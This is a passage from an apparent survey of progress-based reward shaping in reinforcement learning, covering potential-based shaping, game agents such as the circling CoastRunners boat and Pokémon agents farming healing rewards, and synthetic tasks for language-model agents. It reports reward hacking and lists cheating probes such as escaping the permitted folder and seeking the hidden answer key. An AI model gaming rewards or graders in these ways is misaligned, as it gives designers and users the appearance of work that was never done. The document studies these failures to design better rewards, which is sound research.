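If the potential of the last state is zero, the total is −γΦ(first state) whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds from any later state, because the shift in the return from that point on depends only on that state, whichever action the agent takes there. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, expresses this by showing that shaping doesn't change the advantage function, which measures how an action compares with the best action available.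 Klassen adds that the result covers every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping reward is nearly optimal without it.

In the race, the boat starts with a potential of zero. The first time it passes the first buoy, its total discounted shaping reward is γ⁶ = 0.94. If it circles, the total falls to 0.90 after the second pass and 0.60 after the tenth, and keeps shrinking towards zero. The boat still earns 0.99 at the moment of each pass, but it then loses 0.01 for every step it stays past the buoy and 1 when it turns back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. It notes that single steps in a loop can earn some reward, because the constraint applies only to the discounted total.

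The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose the designer rewards plain differences in progress, +1 for passing the buoy and −1 for turning back three steps later, while the learner discounts at 0.99. The loss counts for slightly less than the gain because it comes later, so endless circling is worth 0.58 instead of 0. A boat that can finish would still get more reward by finishing, but 0.58 is more than a boat gets if it tries to finish and never manages to.

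The potential must be zero wherever a rollout can end, and designers tend to forget some of the endings. Suppose Φ is zero at the finish line but stays at 3 when the boat stops at the third buoy. The boat then keeps 3γ¹⁶ = 2.6 points for a race it abandoned. The theorem doesn't limit the size of Φ, so the designer could have chosen ten points per buoy. Stopping at the third buoy would then earn 25.5 points, against 8.2 for finishing. If Φ is also zero at the third buoy when the boat stops there, the boat loses its points and the total is again zero. The boat also loses 3 points at the finish line, so the last step of a perfect race earns 7 points instead of 10. This deduction keeps the comparison between policies fair, although it looks like a bug in the logs.

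Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, it can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. It may still be harmless in the environment at hand, and a designer who knows that environment well enough may be able to confirm this, but the theorem doesn't help with that.

### Rewarding only a new maximum

The potential-based reward penalizes the boat as soon as it goes backwards, but some tasks require going backwards. In parts of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, for example, the player must run back before going on, so some agents trained on it earn a reward only when they exceed their furthest position so far. Under this scheme, the boat would earn a point the first time it passes each buoy and nothing for passing it again. Circling would then earn 0.95 in total, and the only drawback of a detour would be the time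 it takes.

One drawback is that the reward now depends on the past. A boat approaching the first buoy may earn a point or nothing, depending on whether it has passed that buoy before, even if its position, speed and surroundings are the same. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, as *Rewarding Behaviors* explains, rewards depend only on the current state. A policy whose only input is the current camera image can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a network that predicts the policy's return from that image. The usual solution is to add the furthest buoy the boat has passed to the agent's observations, so that it becomes part of the state.

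This makes the reward predictable but doesn't restore the guarantee. In the table, the side channel is the best choice when only the finish counts, but the three points for buoys make the marked course score higher. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly notes that a bonus the agent can collect only once stops repeated collection but can still change which rollouts the agent prefers. The designer can restore the guarantee by using the record itself as the potential and setting the potential to zero at every ending. The agent then loses no points for a detour, apart from the small loss from holding a potential, and its points still cancel when the rollout ends.

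A record also never falls, so it can't penalize an agent for destroying finished work. That is harmless when the agent only has to reach a destination, but it is a serious flaw in building or repair work.

### Keeping the final progress

Potential-based shaping solves the circling problem, but it doesn't help with the groups of failed rollouts described at the start of this section. The cancellation that keeps the best policy unchanged also gives every failed rollout from the same starting point the same total reward, so a method that compares only total rewards still learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

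Shaping can help a learner that estimates the value of intermediate states and corrects its estimates after every step. Such a learner doesn't have to wait for the finish to find out that passing a buoy was a good sign. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shaping with a fixed potential in effect gives the learner better initial estimates.

For group-relative training, Hu and colleagues deliberately break the condition on the last state and keep the final potential. Each rollout earns

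*R* = success + λΦ(final state),

where success is 1 or 0, Φ runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the task succeeds, and λ is the weight of progress. With λ = 0.25, a successful rollout earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. Failed rollouts now differ whenever they end at different levels, so training has something to work with. Only the final state matters, so the boat in the side channel gets full credit for the buoys it went around.

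No single rollout can gain by giving up success for partial progress. But a policy produces many rollouts, some of which fail, and its average can gain from exactly that trade. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* and its failures reach an average progress of φ, its expected reward is

*p*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p*)λφ.

Take an agent that has to repair a database, with one difficult step that decides whether the repair works. Policy A tackles this step first. It succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise reaches only 0.2. Policy B does all the routine work first and mostly runs out of time at the difficult step. It succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise reaches 0.9. With λ = 0.25,

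A: 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.17,

B: 0.05 × 1.25 + 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.28.

If training moves the agent from A to B, the average reward rises by about 60% while the success rate halves. Every score is correct, no bug has been exploited, and B does get further on average.

Hu and colleagues work out how large the difference in success can be. In the extreme case, the failures of the less successful policy end just short of completion and those of the better policy end with nothing. If the success rates are *p*₁ for the worse policy and *p*₂ for the better one, the reward can favour the worse one only if

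*p*₂ − *p*₁ < λ(1 − *p*₁) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2. It is 0.19 for a policy that succeeds in 5% of rollouts, so that policy could in principle outscore one that succeeds in almost 24%. A gap of 20 points would be modest on tasks that agents usually solve, but it covers most of the relevant range on tasks that they solve only 5% of the time, which are the tasks for which designers want a progress reward.

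In the example, lowering λ below 0.08 puts A ahead of B. But the usual form of group-relative training divides the differences in reward within a group by their spread. If all the rollouts in a group fail, their rewards are λ times their progress, and λ cancels in the division. Hu and colleagues note that progress is then the whole objective, however small λ is. At B's success rate, every rollout fails in two-thirds of groups of eight. A smaller λ still matters in groups that contain a success, and in versions of the method that don't divide by the spread.

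A designer can also phase the progress term out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which reduces the shaping rewards during training so that only the original reward remains by the end. The same schedule makes sense for λΦ. The term is most useful when nearly every group fails. Once the policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts, five out of six groups of eight are informative without it. But if λ falls to zero too early, the hardest tasks will again give no signal.

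### What the theorem doesn't cover

Even when potential-based shaping meets all the conditions, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how quickly a learner finds it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the amount of experience a learner needs depends on how the designer defines the potential.

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each state. Every best action then has an expected shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse action a negative one, so one step can be enough to identify a mistake. Nobody has this potential before training, but a rough estimate may do. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent in the intended direction 80%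 of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the number of squares left divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. They also tried half that potential. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, the potential depended on how many flags it had, which is essentially a milestone metric. Klassen concludes that thinking in potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards.

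A bad potential can slow learning down. If the delivery robot's potential rises as its straight-line distance to the door shrinks, the robot gains points all the way into the alley behind the house. To reach the door, it then has to drive 400 metres by road, losing points on the part that leads away from the house. The theorem guarantees that the drive still earns more total reward than staying in the alley, but a robot that has never completed the drive hasn't learned this and might spend most of its training in the alley.

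The theorem also compares exact expected returns, while a real learner has only estimates. Suppose the potential is minus the remaining distance in metres, without discounting, and the robot crashes 30 metres from the door. The crash ends the rollout, so the potential jumps from −30 to 0 and the robot receives 30 points. These points give crashing no advantage over finishing, since driving the last 30 metres would have earned the same 30 points plus the reward for success. But a learner that underestimates its chance of success, or looks only a few steps ahead, may well prefer the immediate 30 points. If the potential is instead the share of the route covered, which is positive, the robot loses points for the same crash. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but they could produce very different half-trained policies.

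Recent work also shows how easily designers can lose the guarantee that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim this guarantee for its generated rewards, which omit the discount correction and can include penalties for standing still. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a less obvious case. In 2015, researchers proposed a way to convert any reward based on the current state and action into a potential-based one, with a potential that depends on the state, action and time. In 2022, other researchers showed that this conversion can change the best policy.

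A potential that changes during training needs similar care. If Φ comes from a model that the designer keeps retraining, the agent may gain points for entering a state under one version and lose a different number for leaving it under the next, so the terms no longer cancel. Some theorems cover changing potentials, but they apply only to bonuses with a specific structure, not to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

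The scale of the reward can also matter. Doubling every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits this to learning without regularization (an added term such as a penalty for departing from the initial policy). With such a penalty, doubling the rewards changes the best policy in the same way as halving the penalty, so the policy moves further towards behaviour that earns more reward.

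Finally, the theorem defines the best policy by the original reward. If the delivery robot's success reward depends only on reaching the door, and not on what happens to the parcel, driving over every kerb at full speed may be optimal even without shaping. Potential-based shaping will keep that behaviour optimal, and a good potential will help the robot learn it sooner.

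## Game-playing agents trained and scored on measures of progress

Games are convenient for studying progress rewards because most keep a score, it is usually clear when a player has finished, and people can play them for comparison. Researchers can also choose how closely the test resembles the reward. In some of the best-known experiments the two were the same number, and in others they overlapped only in part. This choice greatly affected which failures the researchers could see in their results.

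### A boat race scored by its targets

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled instead of racing. Players normally try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives no points for moving along the course, only for hitting targets laid out beside it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games, with the same score serving as the agent's reward and its benchmark result.

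The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

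This agent was therefore better than people at boat racing, as the benchmark measured it. Counting finished races would have revealed the mistake, even to someone who didn't know about the lagoon. Nearly all human players try to finish and pick up targets on the way, so the score may still have been a reasonable way to compare them, but the agent had no reason to play that way.

OpenAI proposed having agents imitate human players or learn from people's ratings of their rollouts, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. It also proposed inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. But an agent that had learned from other racing games that leaving the road does little harm could wrongly apply this where the consequences are more serious.

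### Running right in *Sonic the Hedgehog*

A position-based score closes the lagoon loophole. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark that uses such a score, with 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. An agent earns points in proportion to how far it is to the right of its starting position, and loses them if it moves back left. The points are scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000. Finishing also brings a speed bonus, which starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 time steps, or about five minutes of play. The total is both the reward and the test score.

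This causes trouble when the route doubles back. In Labyrinth Zone Act 2, the player runs right, has to go left for a while, and then runs right again before passing the earlier furthest point. The stretch with no net gain takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 time steps. The agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. When such an agent has to turn back, a point on the far side of the detour is therefore worth only 1% to 5% of its full value, while the first points it loses by going left count almost in full.

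Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents during training only for reaching new maximum positions, which improved performance considerably. But this reward still doesn't show an agent when or how to go back. After training on all 47 training levels, the PPO agent averaged 1,338 points on Labyrinth Zone Act 2, which was one of them, and over 9,800 on several others. The detour may not be the only reason for the low score, since the agent also did badly on some other levels.

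In the test, an agent plays each of the 11 unseen levels for a million time steps, about 18 hours of game time, and can keep learning as it plays. Its scores are averaged over all its rollouts on each level, and those averages are then averaged across the levels. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour. In the table, Rainbow is another standard learning algorithm, and "joint" marks agents that first trained on all the training levels.

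| Player | Preparation before the test levels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Two hours of practice | 7,438 |
| Joint PPO | Training levels | 3,128 |
| Joint Rainbow | Training levels | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| JERK (scripted) | None | 1,904 |
| PPO | None | 1,489 |

JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", is a simple script that ignores the picture on the screen. It runs right for 100 steps at a time with occasional jumps. If its total reward has not risen, it goes left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then runs right again. As the test goes on, it spends more time replaying the button sequences that have earned the most on average. It still scored higher than PPO that had no joint training, which Nichol and colleagues attribute to JERK's perfect memory and its tailored way of exploring.

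An agent can therefore score 1,900 on this metric without any perception. Without JERK for comparison, a reader could easily take PPO's 1,489 as evidence that a neural network had learned to recognise gaps and enemies. For many progress metrics, designers can write a script like JERK in an afternoon, and its score is a more informative baseline than zero.

The single average also hides large differences between levels. Joint PPO scored 8,769 on one test level, close to finishing it every time, and 1,250 on another. The score includes the early rollouts on each level, so it measures how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it ends up playing. By the end of the million steps, joint PPO had reached an average of 3,926.

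The separate test levels also revealed overfitting. Joint PPO kept improving on the training levels for hundreds of millions of time steps, but its results on the test levels stopped improving after about 50 million. The test levels could not have revealed a flaw in the metric itself, because training used the same one. That probably mattered little here, since a level ends at a fixed horizontal position and an agent can't collect all 9,000 points without getting there.

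### Four rewards in *Pokémon Red*

*Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from 1996, has no single direction that leads to the end. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and uses them in battles against other trainers, the most important of whom are the gym leaders. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. They combined four rewards:

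| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each important battle, meeting or step in the story |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map square not yet visited in the rollout |
| Healing | 2.5 times the share of its health that each creature regains |
| Level | 0.5 per creature level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 |

At these rates, one event is worth 400 new squares, and healing one creature from almost no health to full health is worth more than an event.

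Pleines and colleagues tested the agents on seven story milestones, from reaching Viridian Forest to defeating a thief in Cerulean City. Several milestones are also events, so the reward and the test overlap, but an agent can collect a lot of reward without reaching the next milestone. Skilled human players completed all seven in each of 30 playthroughs. The table gives the share of the agents' rollouts that reached four of the later milestones. Brock and Misty are the first two gym leaders, and Bill is a character whose quest unlocks the road to the next city.

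| Agent | Defeats Brock | Reaches Cerulean City | Defeats Misty | Completes Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% |
| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten times the navigation reward | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
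| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited only 35 squares on average and reached no milestones. With ten times the original reward, an event earned only as much as 40 new squares. The agent then explored almost exclusively and avoided even battles and menus, because they used up steps in which it could have found new squares. The right amount of this reward therefore lies between zero and ten times the original, but the designers could not have worked it out from the metric's definition.

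The healing reward caused a different problem. It rewarded health gained but did not penalise health lost, the same omission that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go in circles. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur exploited this in Mt. Moon, the cave before Cerulean City. They fought wild Zubats, which heal themselves by draining Bulbasaur's health, while Bulbasaur used a move that drains health back. These battles could go on almost endlessly and produced steady healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents went to a healing centre for one more reward. They healed 399 times per rollout on average, compared with 13 for the agent in the first row. Almost every rollout got as far as Mt. Moon, but none reached Cerulean City.

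Removing the healing reward had opposite effects on agents whose set-ups differed only in the starting creature. It let agents that started with Bulbasaur reach the city in 26% of rollouts. But for the main agent, which started with Squirtle and rarely exploited the reward, removing it reduced victories over Misty from 27% to 7% and completions of Bill's quest from 11% to zero. Pleines and colleagues explain that agents without the reward stopped using the healing centres, which also serve as the place where a player restarts after losing a battle, so they had to walk back from the first town after each loss.

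Removing the level reward gave the best overall result, an average of 4.6 milestones instead of 4.2. The agent's strongest creature reached about the same level without the reward, presumably because most events are battles that raise levels anyway. The gain in milestones is uncertain, however, because each experiment consisted of five training runs whose results on the later milestones varied widely. Pleines and colleagues also evaluated each run at 25 points during training and reported the point with the best milestone completion. Using the milestones to select agents, though not to train them, probably makes all the figures somewhat too high.

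On several rewarded quantities, the main agent did at least as well as the human players. It completed 52 events to their 50, visited 4,275 squares to their 1,997, and raised its strongest creature to level 27.5 on average, compared with 26.2. Yet it reached 4.2 milestones, while the people reached seven. Time partly explains the difference. The people needed about 17,000 steps to complete Cerulean City, while the agent's limit started at 10,240 steps and grew by 2,048 with every event, but the agent spent the extra time on things that earned reward without advancing the story. It also earned the same 2 points for collecting a potion as for defeating a gym leader. Agents often skipped Misty, a gym leader who is hard to beat and whom the player can leave for later.

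The discount caused another distortion. When agents could choose their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, because Charmander was one or two steps closer and the reward for choosing it arrived slightly sooner. Defeating Brock took over 3,000 steps, and at a discount of 0.997 per step, a reward that far away counts for about 0.01% of its value.

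Besides changing the reward, researchers can improve such an agent by giving it memory. One version had a network with memory, which let it keep track of what it had done earlier in the rollout. It reached Cerulean City in only 49% of rollouts but completed Bill's quest in 48%. The quest takes three simple interactions in the right order, and the agent without memory rarely completed it even though it received information about completed events.

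In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) tried to stop the looping directly. Their agents learned three short tasks at the start of the same game: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. In early attempts, agents paced between two squares to collect small rewards for movement, or pressed the same button over and over. Mudireddy and Patibandla added small penalties for visiting a square more than three times, repeating short patterns of actions and returning to recent positions. Larger penalties had made training collapse because they outweighed the positive rewards.

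Mudireddy and Patibandla classified a rollout as a loop if the agent visited one square more than 10 times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. Loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7% of rollouts. Because this classification uses the same visit counts and detector as the penalties, the large drop shows that the agent learned to avoid what the penalties measured. After training, the agents left the house in about 65% of rollouts, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half their battles. The paper reports no success rates for agents trained without the penalties, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to less looping.

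These are small networks that start with no knowledge of the game, and their results are not a limit on what AI systems can do in it. All the agents that Pleines and colleagues trained got stuck before the third gym, at a tree that the player has to cut down. The researchers note that Anthropic had already announced work on a language-model agent that could earn that gym's badge.

### Learning what progress looks like in NetHack

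The designers of the Pokémon rewards had to guess which behaviour leads to success. For NetHack, a longer and less forgiving game, Bruce, Anand and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise progress from recordings of expert play (*Learning About Progress From Experts*, 2023). The player descends through a dungeon, fights monsters, collects several critical items and must return to the start with one of them. A full game can take experienced players over 24 hours and 30,000 actions.

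The game's score is a poor measure of progress. Players earn points for descending, but also for killing monsters, picking up gold, identifying potions, reading novels and buying advice from a character called the Oracle. Bruce and colleagues cite earlier work which found that maximising the score does not lead agents towards completing the game.

Their method trains a network on pairs of screens from the same recorded game. The network learns to predict how many steps apart the two screens are and which came first. If an expert reached the first screen at step 100 and the second at step 108, the correct answer is 8, or −8 if the screens are swapped. The network predicts this number on a logarithmic scale because games can be very long. During reinforcement learning, the network compares the agent's current screen with the one from eight steps earlier, and the agent earns a small reward proportional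 to the predicted distance, in addition to the reward for the task itself.

Without being told what matters in NetHack, the network learns to respond to whatever changes fairly steadily over expert games, such as newly revealed parts of the map, deeper dungeon levels, experience and better armour. It also responds to gold and the in-game score, so the learned metric shares some of the score's faults. Bruce and colleagues had to remove the game's turn counter from the screen because the network could otherwise have read the answer from it, and an agent would have earned the same reward for waiting as for exploring.

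The choice of experts also affected the result. The recordings came from a public server that beginners and automated programs also use, so Bruce and colleagues kept only the 16,478 sessions played by the ten players with the best record of winning in different roles. Adding more players gave good results when the task was to raise the score, but the ten best players' sessions were the most useful for finding the Oracle, the hardest task in the study.

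Each of the seven test tasks has its own measure of success. In the Oracle task, for example, the agent gets 1,000 points, but only for standing next to the Oracle, who is four to eight levels below the starting level. Intermediate human players did this in about 48% of games. According to Bruce and colleagues, their method made progress on all the tasks with rare rewards, including four on which competing methods earned nothing. On the two tasks with frequent rewards, raising the score and revealing the map, it did about as well as the others. This pattern would be expected if the learned reward mainly helps an agent find its first successes.

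The trained agents accumulated predicted progress much faster than the experts did, and they played more recklessly. The reward probably explains this. An agent earns the most when, within eight steps, it reaches a screen that experts would have taken far longer to reach from the same starting point, and caution slows it down. Experts take their time because they want to survive the rest of the game. The network learned to predict progress from players who were trying to win, but the agent could earn reward just by raising that prediction quickly.

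Recklessness did little harm in these tasks. Rollouts in the Oracle task lasted about 550 steps on average, so an agent could reach the goal before its recklessness got it killed. The results support using the learned metric as a guide through the early game, but they are weak evidence that an agent could follow it to the end of the game. Bruce and colleagues also point out that predicted time is the wrong measure for tasks that repeat or maintain a state. An agent balancing a pole, for example, should keep things as they are, so no screen is further along than another.

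### Lap times in Gran Turismo

In the racing simulator Gran Turismo, measured progress and the actual goal are much closer. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to drive alone around a track as fast as possible. Lap time measures this directly, but it is available only once per lap, and it is hard to tell which of the many steering and braking decisions improved it. The agents were therefore rewarded at every step for the distance they had advanced along the centre line of the track.

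Training rollouts lasted 100 seconds. Without discounting, the total reward is the distance covered in that time. A car that covers more distance in 100 seconds also has shorter laps, so the reward is nearly equivalent to the goal.

Discounting makes the equivalence slightly inexact. For one of the cars, the discount factor was 0.98 per tenth of a second, so progress five seconds ahead counted for only 36% as much as progress now. Braking reduces progress immediately and increases it later, on the way out of the curve, so the first agents didn't brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. Agents ignored a small fixed penalty for touching the wall, and with a large one they braked fully and stood still. Fuchs and colleagues solved this with a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so that a car touching the wall at half the speed receives a quarter of the penalty.

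The resulting agents beat the best human lap times in all three combinations of car and track:

| Setting | Agent | Fastest human | Number of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast car, first track | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 52,303 |
| B: slower car, first track | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 28,083 |
| C: fast car, second track | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 52,335 |

Lap time is a different measure from the reward, so it could have revealed an agent that earned reward for progress without driving fast laps. But each agent set its record on the track and in the car it had trained with. When Fuchs and colleagues moved the agent from setting A to the second track, it got stuck in a hairpin curve and could not finish a lap. In the slower car on its original track, it completed the lap but sometimes ran wide in sharp curves.

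*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) reports an agent that consistently beats the fastest human lap time, and recent work concentrates on how to set the reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive all 552 cars in Gran Turismo 7 on a single 13.6-kilometre track. They varied the weight of course progress, which was 1.0 by default, and kept the other parts of the reward fixed. They also used two procedures to learn a weight from 1,429 comparisons between recorded drives, which always favoured the drive with the shorter lap time.

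| Weight of progress | Average lap time | Cars that failed to complete a lap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 277.71 s | 11.0 |
| 1.0 | 276.03 s | 5.0 |
| 7.0 | 270.72 s | 1.2 |

The highest weight gave the fastest laps and the fewest failures. A car that crashes stops making progress, so rewarding progress heavily also discourages crashing. Too large a reward for exploration ruined the Pokémon agent because it could explore indefinitely without fighting Brock. Lap time was not an independent test in this experiment, because it determined the preferences and helped select which trained agents to evaluate. This is less worrying than it would be for a proxy metric, because a shorter lap within the rules is what the designer wants in a time trial.

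Racing against other cars adds goals that lap time doesn't cover. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions from a one-sentence instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. They scored each agent by its final place in a four-lap race that it started last, behind 19 cars controlled by the game. Final place alone would have rewarded cheating, since some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues therefore moved an agent to last place if it spent too much time off the course or in contact with other cars. They set the limits at the worst values among five trained copies of GT Sophy, an earlier agent that had outraced top human players. They acknowledge that this favours GT Sophy, which can't exceed limits set from its own results.

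When a person commented on the best agent after each round, all ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three finished better on average than GT Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments instead, only three of ten stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The systems can now write rewards that produce agents that outperform the best human players, but they did this much more reliably when a person commented on the results. How closely a generated reward resembled GT Sophy's expert-designed reward had almost no relationship with the agent's final place.

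Muslimani and colleagues also tried to produce an aggressive driving style, using comparisons that favoured drives with more overtaking attempts, collisions and time off the track. Their procedure raised the weight of overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the penalty for collisions to almost nothing. These agents collided more and left the track more often than agents with the default reward. They did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish significantly higher, probably because spinning and running onto the grass cancelled out any time they gained.

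## Language-model agents rewarded for partial completion of long tasks

Cleaning a database has no built-in measure of progress, unlike a racing game, which records how far a car has driven. To reward a language-model agent for partly completing a task like this, a designer needs some way to tell which steps bring the task closer to completion. That information can come from a hidden correct solution, a second model that judges steps, or the agent's own successes and failures. Hidden solutions allow the most exact scoring, but someone has to construct them.

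### Building the solution before the task

People usually write a task first and work out afterwards how to check the result. In TEV, Hu and colleagues, a team from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, reverse this order. One of their training tasks asks the agent to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database with two summary files. A program creates the task in five steps:

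1. It generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions. It also decides which records it will damage later, and how.
2. It divides the work into stages, such as reconciling the transactions and computing the totals, and records which stages depend on which.
3. It writes the correct data to ordinary files and confirms that it can recover the data exactly from them.
4. It damages the files as planned, for example by duplicating some records, deleting others and changing the column layout.
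5. It writes the agent's instructions and stores a set of hidden tests where the agent can't reach them.

The agent gets only the instructions and the damaged files. The pass/fail test compares the finished database with the undamaged data. The progress scorer compares each part of the database with the same data after every turn, for example by measuring how many of the correct records a table contains. Because the correct content of every part is known in advance, scoring a half-finished database requires neither human labels nor a language model.

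The damage must leave the right answer recoverable. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an accounting task, which they built to show that the method also works outside computing and mathematics. The agent must reconstruct the accounts of a fictitious company whose true cash balance is $246 million. The company's annual report gives 239, an amendment 243 and a quarterly report 230, while the latest annual entry in a structured data feed gives 246. Under the instructions, that entry overrides the filings, so only 246 is correct. The totals confirm this, because the assets listed in the original report add up to 1,165 instead of the stated 1,187.

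Coding agents helped write the programs that generate the tasks, and the researchers reviewed the specifications. Each program can produce new tasks without a language model and can make them longer by enlarging the data, for example from 30 customers to 480. The training set has 1,170 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt on them, compared with two minutes or less on the five earlier training sets that Hu and colleagues timed. It solved 29% of a sample of the tasks on the first attempt. Before training, Hu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model solved only 3.2% of the tasks, and 52% of its rollouts reached the limit on text length before the model submitted anything.

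### Eight checks before training

A task enters the training set only if it passes eight automatic checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reward causality | Each part of the reward falls when the work it measures is damaged |
| Exploit resistance | All 14 cheating attempts score zero |
| Role independence | The two reference solvers, the final test and the progress scorer share no code |
| Solver agreement | The two solvers produce identical output |
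| Progress validity | Partial work scores between 0 and 1, and the score rises to 1 along a correct solution and falls when work is destroyed |
| Metamorphic invariance | Rewriting a correct output without changing its meaning leaves the grade unchanged, and outdated outputs fail |
| Six-seed diversity | At least six random seeds produce different tasks |
| Public-contract hygiene | The instructions and input files contain no answers or grading code |

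The 14 cheating attempts, or gaming probes, include submitting an empty output, a copy of the input, or a minimal file in the right format, hard-coding the answers from one version of the task, using file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, and looking for the private answer. Each has to score zero on both the final test and the progress scorer.

These probes rule out fourteen obvious shortcuts, but the designers chose the probes before training. The agent then produces 192 rollouts per training step and may find a shortcut that they don't cover.

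The two graders also share an answer key, so a mistake in the key would affect both, even though their code is separate. Agreement between the two solvers offers some protection, because an ambiguous instruction would probably lead them to different outputs. But coding agents helped write the solvers and could have misread an instruction the same way twice.

### What the progress reward added

TEV rewards success plus a quarter of the final progress. Hu and colleagues credit each turn in a rollout with the change in progress it causes plus all later changes, rather than giving every turn the same credit. Suppose progress after four turns is 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and the attempt then fails. The changes are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.3, so the credits, before weighting, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The fourth turn looks poor against their average of 0.55, even though it contributed a third of all the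 progress, because there was little left to earn. Training therefore compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts of the task.

Hu and colleagues trained an open 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of the smaller tasks, varying only how the reward used progress. They tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each.

| Training reward | Mean score | Mean best score in five attempts | Share of tasks solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
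|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Changes in progress, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| Changes in progress, compared across whole rollouts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
| Current progress, paid at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 9.7 |

Outcome-only training barely changed the model's performance. Each training step also took nearly twice as much computation, probably because the method discards groups in which every rollout earns the same reward and has to generate replacements.

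The solve rates of 0.11 and 0.06 differ by only one task, since they represent two tasks and one task out of 18. The model solved one coding task in every attempt, both before and after training. After training with the progress reward, it also solved one mathematics task in some attempts. The mean score is better evidence because it includes partial credit from all 90 attempts. But all the training runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much of the 0.04 gain would appear again with other seeds.

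Rewarding current progress at every turn gave the same mean score as rewarding changes in progress. In the four-turn example, however, it would give the third turn a reward of 0.6 even though that turn made no progress. Agents trained this way produced longer rollouts and more often reached the text limit before submitting their work. All three progress rewards led to a mean score of 0.28 or 0.29, so the experiment is stronger evidence for rewarding progress than for any particular way of doing so.

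Hu and colleagues also tested whether starting from a hidden solution produces better tasks. In one variant, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote the final test from the files the agent could see. In another, it invented the whole task, starting with the prompt. Models trained on these variants with outcome-only rewards had mean scores of 0.24 and 0.23, compared with 0.25 for models trained on tasks built from hidden solutions. These differences are too small to show that hidden solutions improve outcome-only training. The clearer advantage of hidden solutions is that they make an exact progress score possible.

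### Larger models and other benchmarks

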